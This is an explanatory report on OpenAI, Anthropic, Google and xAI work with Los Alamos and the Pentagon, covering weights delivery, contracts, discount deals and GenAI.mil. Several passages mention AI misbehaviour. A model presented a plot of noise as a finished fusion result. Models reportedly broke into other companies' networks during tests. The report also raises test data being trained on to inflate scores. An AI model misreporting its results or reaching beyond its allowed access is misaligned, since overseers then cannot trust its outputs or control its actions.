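OpenAI had already worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on safety research. In July 2024 the laboratory described a planned experiment to test whether GPT-4o helped people do biology in a laboratory. Participants would carry out a harmless procedure made up of standard tasks, and researchers would measure how much the model improved their accuracy and the share of tasks they completed. The results would help indicate how much a model might assist someone trying to make a biological weapon. Los Alamos also worked with OpenAI to assess o1, the company's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers.

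On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install o1 or a later reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. It made the announcement at a Washington meeting attended by chief executive Sam Altman, members of Congress and Trump administration representatives, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says the company would work with Microsoft on the installation. OpenAI didn't explain Microsoft's role, and Venado is not part of Microsoft's cloud.

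Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs large AI models. It ranked 19th among the world's fastest supercomputers in August 2025. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the NNSA. OpenAI gave the government laboratory a copy of its model's weights, whereas in the arrangements with Microsoft, Palantir and Amazon, the model ran on a technology company's computers.

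#### How the weights got there

In May 2025 OpenAI sent the weights of o3, then its newest reasoning model, to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases with armed security. The only detailed account is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). Its reporter, who toured the laboratory eight months after the weights arrived, doesn't say who described the delivery.

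The precautions make sense because a few storage drives can hold the weights of even a very large model, and anyone who copies those weights gets the product of an extremely expensive training run. Carrying the drives by hand keeps the files off the internet.

Much less is known about how the laboratory has protected the weights since then. Venado has no connection to the wider internet, and the laboratory's campus is fenced off. But OpenAI and the laboratory have not published their agreement or said publicly whether they encrypt the weights on the machine, which employees could copy them, or whether OpenAI can demand them back. OpenAI presumably still owns o3, but its control over this copy depends on the agreement and on the people who run Venado.

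The date of Venado's move to a classified network is also unclear. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the plan in January and said that researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories, would share the machine. On May 8, *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) described Venado's new security work "as it moves to a classified network". On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that o3 was running on Venado after a move "earlier this year".

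Vox dates the move to August and says scientists had earlier used the system for many kinds of research. The laboratory's wording better fits a move that began around May, and August may only be when it was announced. If so, o3 may never have been used for unclassified research on Venado. Either way, it was on a classified network by August 28.

OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier, although the laboratory called o3 the company's latest model. By the time OpenAI held a public event about the laboratories that December, it had released GPT-5.2 commercially. Kevin Weil, the head of its science program, spoke there of "one of our frontier models" on Venado but didn't say which, according to the transcript in OpenAI's *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025). OpenAI may have delivered a newer model without announcing it.

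#### Who uses it and for what

Researchers at the three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, typing questions much as they would to any chatbot. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Los Alamos has not published the number of users.

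The official descriptions of the work are broad. The laboratory's August announcement listed research on how plutonium ages, which affects how long a warhead stays reliable, and on safeguards against biological threats. Teresa Robbins, the acting head of the NNSA, said the agency was already using its computers and AI to analyze diagnostic data, plan experiments and improve how its facilities run.

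The main purpose is to help maintain the nuclear arsenal without test explosions. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. Scientists now combine the records of those tests with computer simulations to predict how an aging or damaged weapon would behave. Vox calls the records "training data" for AI, but the laboratory may be using retrieval rather than retraining o3 on them. The model also may not have access to every secret at Los Alamos, which keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on magnetic tapes, away from any accessible network.

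The simulations run on conventional physics software, but a language model can help scientists decide which simulations to run, write the code and interpret the results. Brian Spears, who directs AI work at Livermore, said at OpenAI's December event that his laboratory was building a system in which one AI agent proposes simulations, another sets them up, and others run them and write code to analyze the output. People remain involved throughout, he said, because the stakes are so high.

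Spears also showed a fusion research problem he had worked on with a recent OpenAI model. He wanted to know how the density of nuclear fuel should change between its hot and cold parts so that burning would spread. The model's first answer was a plot of noise, which it presented as a finished result. After a long exchange, he got a simplified answer he could use as a starting point for Livermore's large simulations. He estimated that the work took a few hours instead of months. He thought the models were still terrible at judging their own results.

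This account comes from one enthusiastic user, speaking at OpenAI's headquarters about work he could show in public. It gives a good idea of how weapons scientists might use o3 on Venado, but there are no published measurements of how well the model performs there.

#### OpenAI's rules and its cleared staff

OpenAI works with a weapons laboratory, although its usage policy prohibits developing weapons. In its January 2025 announcement, OpenAI described the laboratories' nuclear program as an effort to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons around the world. It promised a "careful and selective review of use cases".

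Mike Lang, who directs Los Alamos's National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI tools might help design a high explosive that would not go off if someone dropped it, or find ways to make parts of the nuclear deterrent more cheaply. He was describing possibilities for AI in general. A less sensitive explosive would make accidents less likely, but designing one for a warhead is hard to distinguish from weapons development. OpenAI may have granted the laboratory an exception, as its current policy allows, or it may not count maintaining existing weapons as weapons development. The company has not publicly explained which uses its review permits.

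Reviewing the work also requires people who are allowed to see it. OpenAI said that researchers with security clearances would take part in "consultations on AI safety", so at least some of its staff were cleared by January 2025. It did not say that they work at Los Alamos. The public accounts mention a delivery and a visit by Weil in August 2025, but no OpenAI employees based there.

At least one senior person has moved from Los Alamos to OpenAI. Jason Pruet was the founding director of the National Security AI Office and spoke for the laboratory when it announced the partnership. In a March 2025 interview, *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025), he said that working with industry was "the only possible path" because the companies were so far ahead and investing so much. He joined OpenAI later that year and writes as a member of the company in *What We Learned at the OpenAI Forum* (Pruet,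 2026).

While he was still at Los Alamos, Pruet worried about leaving the largest AI computers to private companies. After the Second World War, the government paid for scientific machines that no university could afford and let universities use them, and he feared the country would lose this arrangement. Venado, a small example of it, gave university researchers access to about 2,500 graphics processors, when a typical university might have 50 or 100.

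Moving Venado to a classified network interrupted several of those unclassified projects. The laboratory plans two replacements, Mission for weapons research and Vision for more open science. Vox expected both in the summer of 2026, but Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) puts their full deployment in 2027 and 2028, with the first part of Mission due in late 2026. The laboratory has not announced whether OpenAI's models will run on them.

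OpenAI and the Energy Department signed another memorandum in December 2025. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes it as a framework for sharing information and discussing later agreements, so it did not commit either side to another installation like the one on Venado.

### Drone defense with Anduril

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons maker that builds military drones and the software that connects them to sensors. The companies said they would use OpenAI's models to help detect, assess and respond to attacks from the air, and they limited the work to defending against drones. OpenAI said this complied with its policies, which still prohibited using its technology to harm people.

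The Washington Post reported that some employees asked on an internal forum how OpenAI would keep Anduril's systems from targeting aircraft with people on board, or keep the military from using the technology in other ways. Others argued that defensive weapons were still weapons. OpenAI's managers replied that the partnership covered only defensive systems meant to save American lives.

The first objection is difficult to answer with a technical safeguard. Software that tracks an approaching aircraft and estimates how dangerous it is could work much the same way whether or not the aircraft has a pilot. OpenAI would have to rely on its contract with Anduril and on detecting any breach.

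## The four Pentagon agreements of 2025

The Pentagon announced its agreement with OpenAI on June 16, 2025, and matching agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* and *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* describe all four in nearly the same words. Each company would build prototypes of frontier AI for "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means office work such as purchasing and personnel. Most of the work would take place in and around Washington.

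The July notice lists AIQ Phase LLC rather than xAI. Ithildin, an anonymous website, reports that AIQ Phase is a Wyoming company registered at xAI's office address in Palo Alto. Even without that report, it is fairly safe to identify AIQ Phase as xAI, because CDAO (2025) named xAI among the winners the same day, and AIQ Phase is the only company the notice lists for that day besides Anthropic and Google.

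CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows." A workflow is the series of steps in a job, and an agentic system carries out some of those steps itself instead of only answering questions. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gives a civilian example: a chatbot can suggest hotels for a vacation, but an agent can also book them with the user's credit card. In a military office, an agent might read a unit's maintenance reports, predict which spare parts will run short and fill in the order forms for an officer to approve.

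CDAO did not say which missions the prototypes would serve. The Pentagon had previously said it wanted AI for intelligence analysis, logistics, data collection and military campaigns (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). CDAO's chief, Doug Matty, spoke of using AI in warfighting, intelligence and business systems.

OpenAI's announcement was milder than the Pentagon's. It said the company would help the Pentagon improve its "administrative operations", including health care for service members, and mentioned cyber defense. The American Bazaar (2025) noted that the word "warfighting" appeared in the Pentagon's notice but not in OpenAI's post. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense (*‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025) that every use had to follow the company's policies, which prohibited developing or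 using weapons. Both descriptions may have been accurate, since the agreement covered office work and military operations, but OpenAI's post mostly left out the military operations.

### One percent of $800 million

The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to each company at signing, or $7,999,992 for all four, about 1% of the $800 million total. Breaking Defense noted that the full sum depended on CDAO using all its options, which are rights to buy more work without an obligation to do so.

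In their announcements, OpenAI, Anthropic and Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google's public-sector business, called the $200 million a "ceiling". Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) described xAI's contract as worth "up to" that amount.

The Pentagon also often commits little money at first. On the day of OpenAI's award, the Air Force announced a contract worth up to $2.18 billion for new electronics in its T-6A aircraft and simulators, and committed $8.8 million, or 0.4% of the maximum. But that contract runs until 2034. Breaking Defense initially thought OpenAI's award looked firmer than most big technology contracts because the Pentagon expected the project to finish by July 2026, leaving only about a year to spend the money.

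The spending records suggest that it was no firmer than the others. HigherGov, a commercial website that compiles federal contract data, has a page for each agreement, titled with the agreement's number. *HQ08832590012*, the page for OpenAI, lists $1,999,999 as the total committed, one dollar more than at the award. The record last changed on March 31, 2026, and the page describes the agreement as half over, which dates the page to about June 2026. The extra dollar is presumably a technicality from some other change to the agreement.

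HigherGov's pages for the other three companies, Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*), Google (*HQ08832590013*) and xAI (*HQ08832590015*), each show the original $1,999,998. The pages date from about October 2025, so they would not include any money the Pentagon committed later.

Each of the four pages lists the agreement's potential value as about $2 million, not the $200 million ceiling, and describes the agreement as fully funded. Officials may never have entered the ceiling in the database, or they may have planned to add each new piece of work and its price as they agreed on it. Either way, there is no public sign that the Pentagon came anywhere near $200 million.

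These records may miss some spending. Pentagon data often reach public databases months late, and an agency can also buy from the same company under a different contract. In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training". According to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*, it committed $3.5 million. That is 75% more than the Pentagon committed to OpenAI under their better-known agreement.

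Sources also differ on how long the agreements last. The Pentagon's notices give July 2026 as the estimated completion date, but Anthropic announced a two-year agreement, and HigherGov's pages for Anthropic, Google and xAI give July 2027 as the end date. OpenAI's agreement was due to end in June 2026, but the Pentagon later extended it by a year. The July 2026 date may have been the target for a first round of work.

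The money was small for the companies, even at the ceiling. OpenAI was reporting annual revenue of $10 billion at the time, so its $200 million ceiling was 2% of a year's revenue, and the $2 million committed was less than two hours' worth. It had also raised $40 billion from investors that March. The combined ceiling of $800 million was less than 0.1% of the Pentagon's annual budget of roughly $1 trillion.

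The form of the agreements may have been worth more to the companies than the first payment. HigherGov lists all four as competitively awarded, so each company had a chance at a much larger production agreement that rivals outside the group might never get to bid on. HigherGov's pages don't give the number of bidders, and neither the notices nor CDAO's announcement explains how CDAO chose the winners.

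The Pentagon relied on the legal condition that a "nontraditional" defense contractor participate significantly. All four pages list such participation and no funding from outside the government. Google could qualify as nontraditional despite its size because the test concerns a firm's history with military cost-accounting rules. The agreements are exempt from those rules and pay fixed amounts, so the Pentagon did not have to audit Google's hourly engineering costs.

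### What the contracts say

For more than a year, the public had little beyond these notices and the companies' own announcements. In September 2026, The Intercept published passages from more than 400 pages of contract papers. It had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The papers include the original agreements with all four companies and some later amendments.

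The released papers are the best source on the agreements, but the Pentagon blacked out many passages. The Intercept mostly quotes phrases instead of whole clauses, so it is sometimes unclear whether a company must do something or merely may. The Pentagon has also said that some of the papers, which concern how often OpenAI's models may refuse military requests, were drafts that it released by mistake. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the request had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers was labeled a draft. Other papers could also be drafts, but several of the main provisions appear in all four companies' agreements, and the Pentagon is unlikely to have sent the wrong version every time.

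The stated aim was to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. The wording may partly reflect the legal limits on which prototypes the Pentagon can buy under this type of agreement, but it still goes well beyond the administrative work that OpenAI emphasized.

#### Information in both directions

All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision. The Pentagon may give the companies test data for military uses of AI, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies give the Pentagon briefings on how well their models perform, case studies, technology forecasts, and advice on its AI strategy. Some of the briefings are classified, so the companies need employees with personnel clearances to give or attend them.

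The test data could help uncleared engineers correct a model's errors on documents they cannot see. Suppose analysts find that a model often misreads secret reports about ship movements. The Pentagon could write a few hundred similar, unclassified reports with the correct readings, and the company could test each new version of its model on them. But the company could also train the model on those reports, which would raise its score without necessarily making it better at reading real ones. The Pentagon should therefore withhold some of its test data from the company.

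The companies also benefit commercially from seeing the Pentagon's plans for future purchases. Few software customers share such plans, let alone customers this large. The four companies also agreed to give feedback on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI, which amounts to advising a buyer on how to buy the kind of product they sell.

Ordinary federal procurement has conflict-of-interest rules for contractors that help an agency decide what to buy. Other transaction agreements are exempt from those rules, though officials can write similar terms into them. The Intercept doesn't report whether they did so in these four agreements. Hiring four competing companies gives the Pentagon some protection against self-interested advice, since Google, for example, has an incentive to point out any exaggeration by OpenAI. It gives less protection against advice that benefits all four companies,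 such as a recommendation to buy more AI sooner.

#### Exercises and forecasts

Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join Pentagon staff in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined crisis and decide how to respond at each stage. For example, participants might start with a cyberattack on a port and discuss which decisions officers would leave to an AI agent and what the officers would do if it made a mistake. These exercises are an inexpensive way to find out whether a tool fits the job before anyone builds it.

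The companies were also to give presentations at technical meetings. In addition, Google was to lead several seminars on deploying AI responsibly and brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI. The Pentagon may have wanted Google's view because cloud companies see many attempted attacks on their own systems.

All four companies were to take part in "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". They would try to predict the dangers of coming models and imagine how someone might exploit them. According to the contracts, this should help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". A company usually knows what its next model can do months before anyone else does. If that model were much better at breaking into computers, the Pentagon would want to repair its own systems before the release.

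#### Refining the models

All four agreements also say that the Pentagon hoped the cooperation would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, among other areas. "Refinement" could mean training a model further, which changes its weights, or only rewriting its instructions and connecting it to better tools. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* reports that Anthropic emphasized working directly with Pentagon teams to fine-tune models on the department's data, so its plan, at least, included changing the weights.

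"Autonomous systems" is just as vague. The term can cover a drone that picks its own targets, an unarmed submarine that maps the seabed, or a software agent that installs security updates, so it does not by itself show that any of the four companies agreed to work on weapons.

#### The missing parts

Later versions of the contracts added new deliverables, but the Pentagon redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's agreement was on its third modification by February 2026, when a further amendment extended it to classified networks.

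The list of work grew, but the total in OpenAI's spending record rose by only a dollar. OpenAI may have taken on more work for the same fee to improve its chances of a production contract. The money for the new work may also have come from another contract, or the records may have been out of date. The public records don't show what the Pentagon paid for the additions, though the redacted pages may.

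### Working with the companies, and trusting them

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies the effects of machine learning on war, told The Intercept that the papers appear to be the first to spell out how closely frontier AI companies work with the Pentagon. She was especially struck that their engineers were working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing."

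The published passages from 2025 support Goodfriend's claim about how closely the companies work with the military. They describe a long-running exchange of staff time, data and plans, which is far more than a software license. They give less support to her claim about the purpose of that work, since they mention intelligence analysis but not targeting or killing. The provision that sends OpenAI's engineers into military commands dates only from February 2026. Goodfriend may still be right about the work, because the redacted deliverables could include targeting, and Claude was already part of the Maven Smart System, which officers use to choose targets.

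She also argues that the contracts cast doubt on the companies' stated limits. Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in 2026 of firm "red lines" on autonomous weapons, long after signing agreements that mentioned autonomous systems. But a company can work on autonomous systems while refusing to work on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's terms already prohibited lethal autonomous warfare when CDAO signed the agreement, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon did not then regard the company's restrictions as a sign of a security risk.

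The limits in OpenAI's original agreement are less clear. Its spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but OpenAI announced those limits with the February 2026 amendment. The only evidence from 2025 is the official's remark to Breaking Defense about the company's usage policies. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts.

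Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects mainly to the risk forecasts. She told The Intercept that asking companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. In her view, the companies have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and tend to stress dangers that suit them, such as an AI arms race or human extinction. Someone who believes in an arms race will want to buy more AI, and talk of extinction makes the product sound powerful. This draws attention away from more ordinary failures, such as a model getting a location wrong. Khlaaf prefers independent assessments and calls it a "subversion of democratic processes" when AI companies judge risks that can kill people.

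Khlaaf also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during tests. She says this raises doubts about whether such companies should help design safeguards for the military. The break-ins also give the Pentagon a reason to listen to the companies, because the public learned about them from the companies' disclosures, and an outside assessor with no access to unreleased models would have had trouble predicting them.

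This conflict of interest does limited harm if Pentagon officials treat the companies' forecasts as one source among several and test the models themselves. The Pentagon has some ability to do this. A CDAO task force spent almost 18 months studying generative AI before endorsing it, with many precautions, in December 2024. The Marine Corps had told its members that fall to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use." The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test new versions of Claude before approving them.

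But testing a finished model is easier than judging a forecast about one that doesn't exist yet, and CDAO was understaffed when it signed the agreements. Breaking Defense reported in June 2025 that important posts had been vacant since the change of administration and that there were rumors the office might be cut or merged. An office in that position is likely to rely on its suppliers for expertise.

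CDAO still has a good argument for involving the companies. It said the awards would give the Pentagon more experience with frontier AI and help the companies understand what national security agencies need. The best models and most of the people who know how to build them are in private companies, which have already spent heavily on development. The Pentagon could not have funded that research with $8 million, or even $800 million. It calls buying commercial products and adapting them a "commercial-first" approach. Reform-minded members of Congress had for years wanted the Pentagon to do more of this, especially in information technology, because they thought commercial suppliers would be better and cheaper than the usual defense contractors.

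The approach only works if the companies learn enough about military work to adapt their products. A model trained for office workers won't reflect how Army logistics officers plan a convoy, and its makers can't fix that without talking to those officers. This is the strongest reason for the briefings and exercises that worry Goodfriend. But the companies don't need to advise on the Pentagon's strategy or forecast their own risks to adapt their products, and the Pentagon could get a second opinion on both.

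CDAO also signed similar agreements with four companies instead of choosing one, which let it compare their models and replace any that performed poorly. It said it was already offering many recent models through an Army platform and its own data systems, including Maven. But the Pentagon still depended heavily on Claude for classified work when it fell out with Anthropic in 2026, so the arrangement was a weaker safeguard than it appeared.

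Other critics are concerned more with how the government makes such arrangements than with the four companies. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argues that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws or regulations. In the university's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), she questions whether this "regulation by contract" is suited to issues such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, considers the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate and warns that President Trump may weaken them further.

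The 2025 agreements illustrate Tillipman's point. Congress debates laws in public, and agencies usually have to publish proposed regulations for comment. By contrast, it took a lawsuit and more than a year to get parts of these contracts released. The Pentagon has legitimate reasons to hide some details, since an adversary could learn from a list of the tasks the Pentagon wants to automate. It is harder to see why a company's general limits on the use of its models should be secret, because all the companies publish such limits for their other customers.

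### AI for a dollar

In the weeks after the July awards, the companies began offering their products to the rest of the government at nominal prices. The General Services Administration (GSA) arranged the deals through OneGov, a program that uses the combined buying power of all federal agencies to negotiate discounts. On August 6, 2025, GSA announced that agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, for $1 per agency. Six days later, it announced a $1 deal for Claude that covered all three branches of government. On August 21, GSA added Google's Gemini at "deeply discounted prices". xAI later offered its products at 42 cents for 18 months, according to Sacra's *xAI Gains Pentagon Inclusion Signal*.

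| Company | Product | Price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1, for all three branches |
| Google | Gemini for Government | "Deeply discounted" |
| xAI | Grok | 42 cents for 18 months |

Sacra, which researches private companies, says xAI charged 42 cents per user. The price may well have been per agency, since OpenAI priced its offer that way. GSA's announcement confirms that Anthropic's deal covered Claude for Government. The district court mistakenly wrote that it covered Claude Gov.

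Through these deals, GSA's customers got finished products that any large business could buy in some form, mostly for office work on unclassified data. CDAO was instead paying for prototypes and the time of people who could build them under the Pentagon agreements.

At these prices, revenue cannot have been the immediate motive, so the companies must have expected something else in return. Every answer from a large model uses computing power that the company pays for. A busy agency would use up its dollar almost at once, and the company would bear the cost of all further use.

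The companies most likely made the $1 offers to win future customers. Carahsoft, which resold Claude to the government, stated in its purchase guide that the $1 offer and access to the product would both end after August 10, 2026. By then, an agency's staff might have spent a year writing instructions for Claude, building it into their routines and getting security officials to approve it. Paying the full price might look easier than starting again with a competitor. Software companies often use free trials this way, and the Pentagon's difficulty in removing Claude from Maven shows how strong the effect can be.

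The timing fits this explanation. Three companies announced deals within about two weeks, and Anthropic responded to an offer for agencies with one that also covered Congress and the courts. The companies would have had less need to hurry if they had only wanted to do the government a favor. Each probably feared that a rival would become the default choice.

They may also have wanted political goodwill. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, suggested that the offers could improve the companies' relations with lawmakers and regulators as Washington considered new AI rules. It added that the companies could learn from federal workers' feedback. There is no direct evidence that the companies sought goodwill, and a company that wanted only customers would have made the same offer. Still, they probably considered it, since the same government regulates them, controls their exports and awards their defense contracts.

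GSA had a simpler reason to accept. Josh Gruenbaum, who heads its purchasing arm, said the low price would help agencies adopt AI faster. An agency can try a $1 product without finding room in its budget or debating whether it is worth the cost. The risk is that the agency learns the real price only after it relies on the product.

The Pentagon awards look like part of the same strategy. A first payment of $2 million would pay only a handful of senior AI engineers for a year, so the companies may well have spent more on the work than they received. OpenAI and xAI both used their awards to launch government divisions, which makes sense only if they expected much more business. If the companies were seeking goodwill, Anthropic did not keep it for long. In February 2026, with more than five months left on Anthropic's $1 offer, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

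## Google and xAI: Gemini and Grok for government

Anthropic and OpenAI reached classified networks through other companies' clouds. Google had its own secure cloud, which the government approved for top secret work before Google put its Gemini models there. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had no comparable cloud and almost no history of selling to the government. But Musk also controlled SpaceX, which had done classified work for years, and SpaceX bought xAI in 2026.

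### Google's air-gapped cloud

Google Distributed Cloud is a package of hardware and software for running Google's cloud services outside its public cloud. One edition stays connected to Google over the internet, and the other is air-gapped, meaning it works with no connection to Google.

Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how a customer gets an air-gapped system. Google first checks the site's space, power, cooling and network connections. It then designs the system and sends the plan to a hardware supplier, which delivers the computers already mounted in racks. Someone downloads Google's software elsewhere, copies it to a portable drive and carries it in. Before installing it, staff calculate a checksum, a short code derived from the files, and compare it with the expected one to make sure no file changed on the way. They also need to bring a copy of the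 manual, since nobody inside can look it up online.

Gemini is one of the services on Google Distributed Cloud. Google designs its own AI chips but uses Nvidia's for this system, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). The system can keep data encrypted while the chips process it, and it logs how people use the models. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, recommends having the model retrieve information from an agency's own documents rather than retraining it on them.

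A customer can run the air-gapped cloud itself or have Google run it in a secure Google data center. Palmer writes in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* that Google decides who may work on the infrastructure, while the agency decides who may use the programs and data on it. A Google technician could therefore replace a broken server without permission to read an analyst's questions to Gemini.

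In 2024 the government authorized this cloud for secret and top secret work by intelligence agencies, and for top secret work by the Pentagon. Google did not announce authorization for the Pentagon's secret data, at IL6, until May 2025. Microsoft had also received top secret approval before IL6 approval.

Google's announcements make it hard to tell when agencies could first use Gemini on the air-gapped edition. In April 2025, Shirodkar described Gemini as available there, but also said a public preview would start in the third quarter. In May, Palmer (2025) wrote that it was available "now" for secret and top secret work. Google announced general availability only in August, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. US agencies may have had early access, but SiliconANGLE's list of early customers includes none of them and consists mostly of Singaporean government bodies and Asian companies.

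By April 2026, Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* listed Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash among the services covered by the IL6 authorization. The list has no version numbers, so readers can't tell from it how far the models on secret networks lag behind the public ones.

Google also sells a portable version of the air-gapped cloud in a rugged case, for places such as ships and field headquarters. The device can stay disconnected indefinitely. Palmer's announcement mentions translation, speech recognition and software that reads printed text, but not Gemini.

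Google gives up some control over Gemini when the model runs on an air-gapped system. In one form of the connected edition, the machines running Gemini must regularly send Google evidence over the internet that nobody has tampered with them. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, they shut down until it returns, according to Google Cloud. Google could presumably use this mechanism to cut off a customer. It can't do that to an air-gapped system, so its position there is much like that of Anthropic, which told a court that it had no "kill switch" for deployed models.

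When Google runs the data center, its own employees maintain the computers that hold Gemini's weights, while Anthropic has to trust Amazon and Palantir with Claude's. This should make it easier for Google to prevent theft and install updates. It would probably help less in a dispute with the Pentagon, since switching off a military system from inside a government-approved facility would be a drastic step, whatever the contract said.

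When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in February 2026, it was still relying on Claude for its classified work, even though Gemini had been available for secret and top secret work on Google's own cloud for about nine months. Google's first big success with Gemini at the Pentagon was in unclassified office work.

### Gemini for Government

Google announced Gemini for Government in August 2025, six months after it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The product is a package of office tools built around the Gemini models. *Introducing 'Gemini for Government'* (Dahut, 2025) lists a search engine for an agency's own files, image and video generators, and NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents a user has chosen. The package also includes ready-made agents for research and brainstorming, and employees can build their own. Administrators control who may use each agent.

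The tools have security features approved at FedRAMP High. Agencies can adapt a model to their own work through Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers.

The price was 47 cents per agency, less than half of what OpenAI and Anthropic had asked earlier that month.

GSA said the offer would be valid through 2026. According to *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* (Khalsa, 2026), the reseller Carahsoft later gave September 30, 2026 as the last day to buy at that price, which covered the first 12 months. Agencies that bought just before the deadline will therefore face the full price in the fall of 2027.

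### GenAI.mil

On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website where its military personnel, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial AI models for unclassified work. Gemini for Government was the only model at first. The Pentagon certified the site for controlled unclassified information at IL5, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025).

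The site can also use Google Search, which an air-gapped system can't do. The Pentagon said this "dramatically reduces" hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Search probably does help with questions that a web page can answer, but it won't help much with questions about a unit's internal plans.

The Pentagon pushed GenAI.mil hard. On launch day, posters and an email from Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the tool was legitimate and that he wanted everyone to use it, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Users had mixed reactions at first, but within two months five of the six military branches had made it their preferred AI platform (DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to*).

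Officials had said from the start that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow Gemini onto GenAI.mil. The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out. The Pentagon announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2026, and that June *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported when it was expected to arrive. ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. Until then, Google had been the site's only supplier of AI models for almost nine months, though the site was meant for more than three million people.

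OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil closely resembles the commercial ChatGPT. People can chat with it, upload files, organize work into projects and make custom versions for repeated tasks, such as filling out travel forms. The Pentagon recommends it for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration. Both new models have IL5 approval, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

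#### Counting the users

Officials have announced a new user count almost every month.

| Date (2026) | Number | What officials said it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | 1.1 million | Unique users since launch |
| April 23 | Over 1.2 million | "Discrete" users |
| May | 1.3 million | Users, with more than 57 million prompts |
| June 12 | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" |
| July 2 | Almost 1.7 million | Users |
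| September 22 | 1.7 million | People who "have used" the site |
| September 22 | About 500,000 | People who use AI "pretty much every day" |
| September 24 | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

Most of these figures count everyone who has used the site at least once, so they can only rise. Someone who tried GenAI.mil in December and never returned counts the same as someone who uses it all day. The July figure, from Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, was more than half of the roughly three million people with access.

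The number of prompts is a better measure of how much people used GenAI.mil. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, or about 44 each since the December launch. That is roughly two a week, although the true rate was somewhat higher because not everyone started in December. By the same rough calculation, government employees who used the ordinary ChatGPT in 2024 sent about four a week.

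These figures don't fit Emil Michael's remark in June, reported by DefenseScoop (2026), that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". If the 1.3 million users in May had each sent just one prompt a day, they would have sent 57 million prompts in 44 days. Michael's number closely matches the running total of users for that month, so he was probably counting everyone who had tried the site as a daily user.

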